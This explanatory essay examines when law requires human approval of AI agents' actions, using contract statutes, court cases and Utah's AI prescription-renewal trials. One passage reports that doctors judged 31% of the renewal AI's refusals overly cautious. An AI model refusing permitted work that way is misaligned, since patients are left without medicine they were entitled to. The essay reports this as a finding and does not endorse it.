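# Where the law requires a human to approve what an AI agent does, and how to tell

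## What it means for the law to require a human

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions, such as paying an invoice, filing a document or ordering a medicine, as well as producing text. Whoever runs the agent mostly decides whether a person has to approve those actions. For some actions, though, a statute, a regulation or a duty developed by courts requires a human somewhere in the process, and running the agent without one breaks the law. Legislators wrote many of these rules for doctors, bankers and notaries long before AI agents existed, and the rules differ a good deal in what the human has to do.

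Suppose an agent handles prescription renewals. A patient with high blood pressure is running out of tablets and requests a renewal online. The agent checks who the patient is, reads the drug and dose from a photograph of the bottle, and checks the prescription record in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. Then it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, passes the case to a doctor, or turns the request down. These steps come from Doctronic's plan in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes this pilot and three other AI pilots in the state.

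A law could require a doctor to approve each prescription renewal before the agent sends it to the pharmacy. It could instead let the agent send renewals on its own while a doctor monitors them and can block individual renewals or shut the agent off. Or it could let the agent decide alone and give patients whose requests it refuses the right to have a doctor decide again. The software might be identical in all three cases, but the doctor's workload and the kinds of mistakes the doctor can catch would differ. An appeal, for instance, mostly helps with wrong refusals, because patients who receive tablets they should have stopped taking have no reason to complain until the tablets make them ill.

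Legislators have tried several of these arrangements, but their wording does not always make clear which one they chose. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, surveyed recent US bills and found that a human might decide from the outset, or become involved only on appeal or on request. Some bills forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI. Others call for a "final" human decision-maker, or for "involvement", "oversight" or "affirmative review". European law varies similarly. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), suggest that the EU might consolidate its scattered provisions and properly define oversight, intervention and review.

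### Commitment, and where the person stands

Commitment is the step at which an action takes legal or practical effect, such as sending the prescription or releasing the payment. Everything before it is preparation and can still be discarded. A refusal also has a moment of commitment, when the patient goes away without tablets, even though the system sends nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) insists on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The prescription agent does all four when it predicts that the renewal is safe, recommends it, decides on it and sends it, but a law may apply to only one of these steps.

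US law on controlled drugs, such as strong opioids, already distinguishes between preparing and committing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a secretary or agent may prepare a prescription for the practitioner's signature, and the practitioner is responsible if it does not conform to the law. According to slides from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), practitioners cannot delegate the signing. In that rule, "agent" has its older legal meaning of someone with authority to act for another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not an agent in that sense. Below, "agent" always means the software.

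A human in the loop is a person whose decision is required before an action takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene, but actions take effect without waiting for that person's decision. People use "human in the loop" for nearly any kind of human involvement, partly because the phrase has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training.

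The clearest test is causal. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) drop the picture of a loop and ask what would happen if the person did nothing. If the process could not then produce a decision, the person is constitutive of it, a "gate". If the process would continue anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is corrective, a "switch". For example, if the renewals pile up unsent while the doctor is at lunch, the doctor is in the loop, but if they keep going out, the doctor is at best on the loop.

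The test separates arrangements that look almost the same on a screen. On an older, influential scale of automation, a computer at level five acts if the human approves, while a computer at level six acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels, and for legal purposes they seem right, because the human's silence stops the action at level five but lets it go ahead at level six. A system that sends each renewal unless a doctor objects within ten minutes would probably not satisfy a statute that requires a doctor's approval, however diligent the doctor. If the process cannot proceed without the doctor's sign-off, that sign-off remains a gate even if the doctor gives it in two seconds.

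Corrective roles also differ in timing. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous if the person can step in before the individual decision takes effect, however long the decision is held. A clinic that holds all renewals overnight so that a doctor can check them before release therefore has synchronous supervision. A doctor who reads yesterday's log is supervising asynchronously, and can change how the agent behaves tomorrow but can't stop the prescriptions it has already issued. A doctor who draws up the list of drugs that the agent may renew, and revises it as results come in, exercises what they call anticipatory control. They expect this last form to matter more as agents become too fast for anyone to follow live. The Utah trial is meant to move from synchronous to asynchronous supervision. In the plan described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*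 (2026), a doctor first approves each renewal, later reviews each one soon after it is issued, and finally reviews only a sample.

Appeals fit the scheme less well. A reviewer on appeal changes an individual decision, which asynchronous supervision, as the scheme defines it, does not do. But the change comes after the decision has taken effect, and usually only because somebody asked for it. It seems best to treat review on appeal as a separate position.

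### What the person has to be able to do

A law can require that someone be involved in the decision, have the power to stop the system, or be accountable for the result. A person can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A person's place in the causal chain therefore does very little to determine what they can do or who is liable when something goes wrong.

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the operation consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They have in mind above all the EU's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Under their definition, approving renewals does not by itself make a doctor an overseer. The doctor can stop a renewal by withholding approval, but sees only one renewal at a time. If the agent begins to misread one manufacturer's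 labels, the doctor may never notice the pattern, and may lack the authority to shut the agent down even if he does. One person can be both approver and overseer, but Baum and Laux warn that someone busy keeping the process moving will find it harder to view it from outside, and they suggest a second, independent overseer higher up. A person who approves everything without reading it is in the loop but provides no oversight, a problem that has its own research literature.

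Responsibility can be separated from control just as easily. The practitioner who signs a controlled-drug prescription is responsible for a document that somebody else may have drafted. Khan describes a federal proposal that would let healthcare workers override a clinical system's output, and a California bill that would protect them from liability when an AI system causes harm. A nurse covered by both would have power over the system without being liable for the harm it causes. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite arrangement, in which workers take the blame for a system's failures. The Utah agreement provides for a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The doctor does not review the renewal, and the licensing division promises not to discipline the doctor for it.

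No one can follow the rule "a human must be involved" without knowing what the human must provide. If the law requires a prescriber's judgement and liability, an operator who hires a receptionist to press the approve button has involved a human but has not met the requirement.

### Laws reserve particular acts

Whether the law requires a human depends on the specific act, not the industry. In healthcare, no doctor has to approve reminding a patient that the tablets are running low or finding the nearest open pharmacy. Authorising the renewal, however, is a reserved act, which only the holder of a particular licence or office may lawfully perform. State and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and Utah had to waive its own requirements to let a company's system renew them. For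 a trial period, the system may "authorize the renewal" of a verified prescription for drugs on an agreed list, while the company's other services stay under the ordinary rules.

Drafters of newer laws also focus on individual tasks. Khan cites an Illinois nursing bill that would bar AI from specific tasks: nursing assessments, care plans, and decisions on triage, admission, discharge or transfer. The list doesn't cover the thousands of other things a hospital does. Similarly, bank software that reports a balance raises quite different legal questions from bank software that turns down a mortgage.

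Baum and Laux reach the same conclusion by looking at causes, using a car as their example. The car might need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brake in an emergency too quickly for anybody to intervene. Whether a human is in the loop depends on which of these three processes is meant, so there is no single answer for the whole car. How finely to divide processes is a matter of judgement, since one could divide a single renewal into a dozen steps. Dividing them at the points of commitment usually works.

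Regulated autonomy is agent action for which the law requires a person either to take the committing step or to supervise. Unregulated autonomy is agent action for which the law requires neither. The terms apply to individual acts, so one agent can move between the two several times in a minute. "Unregulated" acts are still subject to privacy law, consumer law and ordinary liability for harm. Even the Utah agreement, which lifts a licensing rule, leaves injured patients every remedy they had before.

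### Demands that do not come from the law

Many of the people who now approve agents' work do so because a company, a supplier or an insurer wants them to. A hospital can require a pharmacist to review every prescription renewal an agent produces, and can drop that policy a week later. An insurer can make a clinic's cover depend on a doctor's approval. If the clinic then stops getting that approval, it could lose its insurance even if it broke no statute.

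Suppliers' contracts can go further than the law. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which governs others' use of its Claude models, requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk output before anyone relies on it or puts it into effect. This covers recommending a particular investment and preparing a tax return for someone to sign, though many people already file their taxes with ordinary software and no accountant. The reviewer must have authority to change the output and remains responsible for it. For equipment that could cause physical harm, the policy instead requires a qualified person who can observe the machine and stop it at any time. Users who don't comply risk losing access to the models. Union contracts can also require human review, and Khan regards the review clauses that unions have negotiated as templates for legislation.

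Voluntary standards are the easiest to mistake for law, especially when a government publishes them. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for agents that calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

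Legal mandates and private demands differ in who can lift them and what happens to someone who ignores them. The parties to a contract can renegotiate it, but only a legislature, a regulator with the power to grant waivers, or a court can remove a legal mandate. The two overlap somewhat, because courts enforce contracts and might well consider a voluntary standard when deciding whether a company was careless. Still, meeting a private demand does not satisfy a legal one. Anthropic's policy states that its requirements do not replace local law. An approval can also meet a company's own procedure but be worth little outside it. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an approval typed into the workplace chat program Slack has uncertain legal effect when the approver gives it and carries less weight as evidence later.

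### The six legal mechanisms

Six mechanisms account for most of the legal mandates, and a single action can fall under more than one.

1. Licensing laws reserve certain acts to people who hold a particular licence or office.
2. Signature rules call for an attestation, by which a named person vouches for the content of a document and answers for it.
3. Fiduciary duties oblige a person or firm to act with loyalty and care in someone else's interest, and supervisory duties oblige a firm to keep watch over work done in its name.
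4. Segregation of duties stops any one party from both starting and approving the same transaction.
5. Limits on automated refusals require a person to make or review an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces or withdraws something a person sought or had.
6. Staffing rules require a qualified person to be on hand, or at the controls, while a machine such as a vehicle or a reactor is running.

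## Actions that software may take on its own

An agent may act without anyone's approval where none of those six mechanisms applies. A private firm may do anything the law does not forbid, and using software to do it rarely changes that. An agent can reorder printer paper, book a meeting room or answer a customer because no statute requires a person to do those jobs. But the paper supplier will want to know whether the order is binding if nobody at the buyer's office knew about it.

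The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action, or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing it at the time. Under the Act, a contract does not lose its legal effect solely because such a program helped to form it, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents.

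State law is more detailed. Under section 14 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent can also contract with a human, as when a shopper orders a book from a website. UETA is a model text that each state enacts for itself, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction* copies section 14 word for word.

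Contracts normally rest on people's intentions, but nobody can intend an order that nobody knows about. The Commissioners dealt with this in their official comments by finding the intention in the programming and use of the machine. The English High Court reached a similar result without a statute in 2007. It concluded that insurers had undertaken to honour policies their software issued automatically, even if the insurers were temporarily unaware of them, as the Singapore Court of Appeal recounts in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

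The Commissioners had fairly simple programs in mind, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. But they thought software could conceivably one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

### Whose act it is

E-SIGN requires that an agent's action be attributable to the person to be bound, but leaves courts to decide when it is. UETA treats an electronic agent's action as that of the person using it, just as an employee's authorised order is the employer's. UETA's comments call the software a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results.

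The condition matters most when someone disputes who was using the tool. A company can argue that an order for laptops was never its act if a hacker stole its password and set an agent to place the order in the company's name, but not if its own agent ordered the wrong laptops. In cases between these two, Baker McKenzie expects courts to draw on the ordinary law of agency. They might ask what permissions and credentials the company gave the software, and what it led the other side to believe about the software's authority.

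Many businesses now rent agents from a supplier that runs the system, which makes "the user" harder to identify. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, addresses this problem. Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing the system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide lists factors for identifying that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The model law also covers systems that may respond differently to the same input, as most AI agents do. It has no force until a country enacts it.

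### What the contracting statutes leave out

UETA does not cover the making of wills, codicils (amendments to wills) or testamentary trusts (trusts that a will sets up). E-SIGN also excludes wills. UETA leaves out most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the states' common body of commercial law, including its articles on cheques and funds transfers. It does so because a change to a payment system affects many parties besides the buyer and seller. UETA also covers only dealings between two or more people, so a health care power of attorney that someone signs alone usually falls outside it.

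UETA's exclusions do not ban automation, but anyone who wants to automate an excluded document has to look to other law for permission, because UETA does not make the document valid. Banks, for example, automate enormous numbers of transfers under other rules. A transaction that UETA does cover remains subject to every other law that applies to it. UNCITRAL's guide makes the same reservation for laws that "limit, prohibit or otherwise regulate" automated systems. An agent can therefore form a valid contract to supply a medicine without gaining any right to prescribe it.

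### When the software gets it wrong

*Quoine* was a harder test of the default rule than an agent ordering the right paper at the right price, because it involved trades that no human would have approved. Algorithmic trading has its own supervisory rules, but they were not at issue. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own program placed most of the standing offers there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update that program, which lost access to outside prices, and few offers were left. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

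That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program defaulted to 10 bitcoin per ether whenever it found too few other offers. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the programs had formed binding contracts, though no one on either side knew of them, and that Quoine had broken its own contract with B2C2 by cancelling the trades. Quoine's main defence was mistake. The majority found that the customers had been wrong about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract, and that B2C2 had neither known of any mistake nor set out to exploit one. Because B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the majority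 looked at what its programmer knew between writing the code and the trades. The programmer had chosen the 10-bitcoin price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm in unusual conditions, and learned of the breakdown only after the trades.

Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and the programmer's email to Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" was good evidence of that. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". His view seems fairer on these facts, though it leaves traders less certain that a completed deal will stand. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because of the mistake, but even he did not object that no human had approved them.

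The majority's method is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model. The agent's developers may know nothing about the purchase, and its user may have typed one sentence of instructions a month earlier. *Quoine* leaves open whose state of mind should count in that case, a question that *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses.

The best-known chatbot case involved much less money. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused his claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for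 its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

In *Moffatt*, the airline lost for negligent misrepresentation, though people often cite the case as one in which a chatbot made a contract. The airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that what its chatbot told customers was accurate. So an agent can cost its user money without agreeing to anything. Courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay for chatbots' invented answers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

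Courts have still issued few rulings on AI agents specifically, and the main ones concern access to computers. Baker McKenzie describes an online marketplace's suit against the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts. A district court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent, rejecting the argument that it necessarily had whatever permission its user had, but a stay suspended the order pending appeal. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that the person who directs an agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible (PYMNTS, *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers*, 2026). The ruling attributes the act to the same person as the contracting statutes do, though it does not decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

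California has also barred arguments like Air Canada's by statute. Baker McKenzie notes that defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer plead that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### An order for 10,000 valves

Suppose a manufacturer needs 1,000 brass valves at $4 each, but its AI purchasing agent orders 10,000. The supplier's software accepts the order within a second, and the bill comes to $40,000 instead of $4,000. Nobody at either company notices until the delivery arrives.

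The contract is with the manufacturer because, under UETA, the order is the manufacturer's act. The two programs could form a contract without anyone reviewing it. The agent is not a legal person, so it has no obligations under the contract. Its developer is not a party to the sale, but the manufacturer may have a separate claim against the developer if the software was defective.

The rules about mistake determine whether the manufacturer can get out of the contract. In their comments on section 10, the Commissioners discuss a similar case in which a buyer's system changes an order for 100 widgets to 1,000. The manufacturer can avoid the order if the two companies had agreed on a procedure for catching such errors, the manufacturer followed it, and the supplier skipped a check that would have caught the error. Without an agreed procedure, the general law of mistake applies.

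In the US, the manufacturer's best argument would be that the supplier had reason to know of the mistake. Ten years of monthly orders for 1,000 valves would support that argument, but a supplier whose customers often buy 10,000 at a time would have little reason to suspect a mistake. Singapore's courts are stricter, requiring that the supplier either actually knew of the mistake or ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. An optional article in UNCITRAL's model law would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it.

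Whether the manufacturer is bound also depends on the kind of error. If the manufacturer told the agent to buy 1,000 and the agent added a zero, the mistake is about the quantity, which is a term of the contract. If the agent misread a sales forecast and calculated that the manufacturer needed 10,000, the order states that quantity correctly and the mistake is in the reasoning behind it. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, a mistake in the reasoning would probably not release the manufacturer from the contract, even if the supplier had been paying attention.

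Suppose a manager had glanced at the order and clicked "approve" without noticing the extra zero. The manufacturer would still have a contract, and a court would still ask what the supplier knew. The approval might serve as evidence, because it is harder to call an order unexpected after a manager has approved it. But a manager's approval, or the lack of it, would not by itself determine whether a contract exists or what the supplier knew.

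UETA treats people more leniently than software when they make certain mistakes. An individual who mistakenly types 10,000 into a supplier's automated website can undo the order if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule doesn't apply when an agent makes the same error. It depends on who made the error and how the website works, not on whether anyone approved the purchase.

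The companies can also require approval by contract. If they agree that a manager must confirm any order above 5,000 valves, the supplier may be unable to enforce an unconfirmed one. The European Law Institute is developing standard terms for automated dealings between businesses, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft.

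### Why liability is not a mandate

Liability can lead to human review even where the law doesn't require it. If the manufacturer has to pay for bad orders, it will probably have someone check the large ones. The Commissioners likewise expected the right to undo a mistaken order to encourage businesses to add confirmation screens.

The manufacturer, though liable, can still decide whether checking orders is worthwhile. Suppose it places 20,000 orders a year and one goes wrong as above, leaving it with $36,000 of unwanted valves. Paying someone $3 per order to check them all would cost $60,000. The manufacturer can lawfully skip the checks and absorb the loss, or check only orders above $10,000.

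Where the law requires a human to approve an act, expecting a good result is no defence for acting without approval. If the law requires a doctor to authorise a prescription renewal, an agent that sends one without that authorisation breaks the law, even if the patient needed those tablets and recovered. In other cases the unapproved act is void, and paying damages does not make it valid.

A legal requirement for human approval and liability for mistakes can feel alike in practice. A company may treat a small fine for skipping a required approval as a running cost, while the threat of enormous damages can deter it as effectively as a ban. The law requires human approval if the action would be unlawful or void even when the agent, acting without approval, got everything right. If nobody would have any complaint in that case, there is only liability.

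A single message can fall under both the model law and a separate statute that requires a human decision. UNCITRAL's guide gives the example of an automated system that rejects an insurance claim. Under the model law, the rejection does not lose its legal effect merely because no human reviewed it. But a separate statute may forbid the insurer to refuse the claim without a human decision, and the model law does not override such a statute.

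## Acts reserved to licensed professionals

Licensing laws keep AI agents out of parts of medicine, law and therapy, though most of these laws don't mention software. A statute defines a profession's work, forbids anyone without a licence from doing it, and offers the licence only to people who have completed the required training and passed the required examinations. Utah's definition of practising medicine, for example, includes diagnosing, treating or prescribing for any human disease. No program is eligible for a medical licence, so a company whose program prescribes on its own is practising medicine without one. Regulators can pursue the company and the people who run it.

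States sometimes change who may perform a reserved act. Utah has extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. It also lets a pharmacist supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A Utah trial is testing whether dental hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). In all these cases, the act passes from one licensed person to another. Letting software prescribe goes further, because no licensed person would make the decision.

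### Preparing the work and performing it

An agent can do nearly all the work that leads up to a reserved act. It can summarise a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis and draft the prescription, as long as a doctor makes the decision. Paralegals and medical scribes have long worked on similar terms. But a doctor who merely signs decisions made by someone unlicensed risks discipline for assisting unlicensed practice. This is presumably why Utah promised not to discipline the named prescribers in its renewal trial.

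Utah may soon write the distinction into statute. In November 2026 its AI office posted a draft bill, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Under the draft, an "assistive" system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts before a provider reviews the action, under an approved written protocol, much as a nurse gives flu vaccines under a doctor's standing order. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. A doctor who checks yesterday's prescriptions would not meet that definition, so the later phases of Utah's trials would count as directive or autonomous.

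### What Utah waived

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a government waives specified rules for a supervised trial. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024, open to companies in any industry. The state signed its agreement with Doctronic, the prescription-renewal company, in October 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced the trial in January 2026 (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*).

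In the agreement, which the Utah Department of Commerce published, the state's licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. The promise lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either the AI office or the company can end it at any time. The agreement did not give the software a licence, and it leaves all other law in force.

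The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Its list of 191 drugs includes birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled drugs, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Patients pay $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

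Doctronic's trial has three phases, and two later prescribing trials, Legion's and Nolla's, follow the same design. Legion's covers renewals of maintenance psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. Nolla's covers first prescriptions.

| Trial | Phase one: doctor approves before release | Phase two: doctor reviews afterwards | Phase three: doctor reviews a sample |
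|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals, 191 drugs) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion (renewals, psychiatric drugs) | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla (first prescriptions and refills, acne) | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily | Sample each week |

A company has to show good results in one phase before it can move to the next. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time in phase one and more than 99% in phase two. Doctronic's agreement also has a benchmark for how often doctors agree with its AI, but gives no figure.

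No published account shows any of these trials going beyond phase one, and the review of each case would end only in phase three. Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nolla started only in the autumn of 2026. A doctor still had to approve each prescription Doctronic's system renewed, although some coverage, such as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, describes the system as renewing them autonomously.

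### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The second doctor's approvals raised the share of recommended renewals approved to 97%.

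The 91% figure seems the better measure of agreement. The second doctor saw only cases where the first had hesitated, so the second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. Neither figure would reach the 98% that Utah set for Legion.

Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew prescriptions and called the other 31% overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, which would spare some patients a wait but make mistaken approvals matter more.

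These numbers come from a small sample, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews, though the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, a doctor could approve the renewal without knowing about the symptom.

About three months into the trial, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the reported disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for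 later phases.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 (some press accounts date it to March), 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

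The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that the trial already met the standard of care because doctors were reviewing every renewal, and that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also reminded the board that the board's role was advisory. The doctors' review answers the objection only for phase one. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review but objected to the goal of eventually sending renewals out without a doctor's prior sign-off.

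Criticism led the state to propose stricter terms. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and asking patients about bleeding before every refill of three blood thinners. It also wanted recent laboratory results on file for some drugs, despite its statement that the list already excluded drugs needing routine monitoring. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office wanted neither term to apply to renewals.

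The office has since formed a joint working group with the board. Hooper Lundy, a health-care law firm, suggests that similar disputes could follow in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also have sandboxes.

### First prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals, which start from a licensed prescriber's earlier decision, and let Nolla's AI issue first prescriptions for acne treatments that adults apply to the skin. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose among preapproved treatments. It does not handle severe acne or, for now, prescribe tablets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

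The state approved two other trials at about the same time, one for routine refills and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans. Neither had begun by 8 October. All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### Why a state's waiver may not be enough

Utah can waive only its own rules. A federal statute, 21 U.S.C. 353(b), allows a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law" to administer it, or as a refill that the prescriber has authorised. Dispensing the drug any other way makes it "misbranded", which violates federal law, so the pharmacy is at risk as well as the AI company.

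Under the words "licensed by law", the states largely decide who may prescribe, so a state might try to satisfy the federal statute by licensing software outright. Utah has only promised not to enforce a licensing law, which does not make the software licensed. Doctronic's renewals carry the name of a licensed prescriber, and a doctor approves each one in phase one, so they raise little difficulty under the statute yet. In later phases, the named prescriber might never have seen the prescription. No court seems to have decided whether a prescriber's name alone would satisfy the statute.

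The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, which raises a second federal question. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a device that needed the agency's permission before the trial. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that they would not say whether they had approached the FDA. The Associated Press reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Doctronic's trial. The agency could change its mind, and declining to intervene would not change the law.

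The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act so that an AI system could count as a practitioner licensed by law. To qualify, the system would need a state's authorisation to prescribe and the FDA's approval, clearance or authorisation. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

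### Devices that diagnose without a clinician

Federal law already lets some software make a diagnosis alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. The FDA has since authorised competing products.

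State licensing laws have not kept these devices out of clinics, probably because a clinician orders the test and acts on the result, as with a blood test, while the software itself cannot treat anyone.

Under the Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations, a qualified physician must interpret each mammogram, and the report must name that physician. Software may mark suspicious areas or offer its own reading, but a clinic that relied on software alone would break federal law, however accurate the software was. Congress has made no such rule for photographs of the retina, which are also examined for disease.

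### Safety, access and cost

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to replace temporary waivers for AI medical services with a permanent licensing system. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already given an AI a medical licence. He does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and sit examinations for years.

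Supporters of automated renewals argue mostly that they improve access to care. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. A supporter quoted by Medical Economics (2026) says that someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for three weeks may skip doses and risk a stroke. Cost is another argument, since Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, almost ten times the price of an automated renewal. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) adds that a trial can reveal which steps in the usual process protect patients and which only cause delay.

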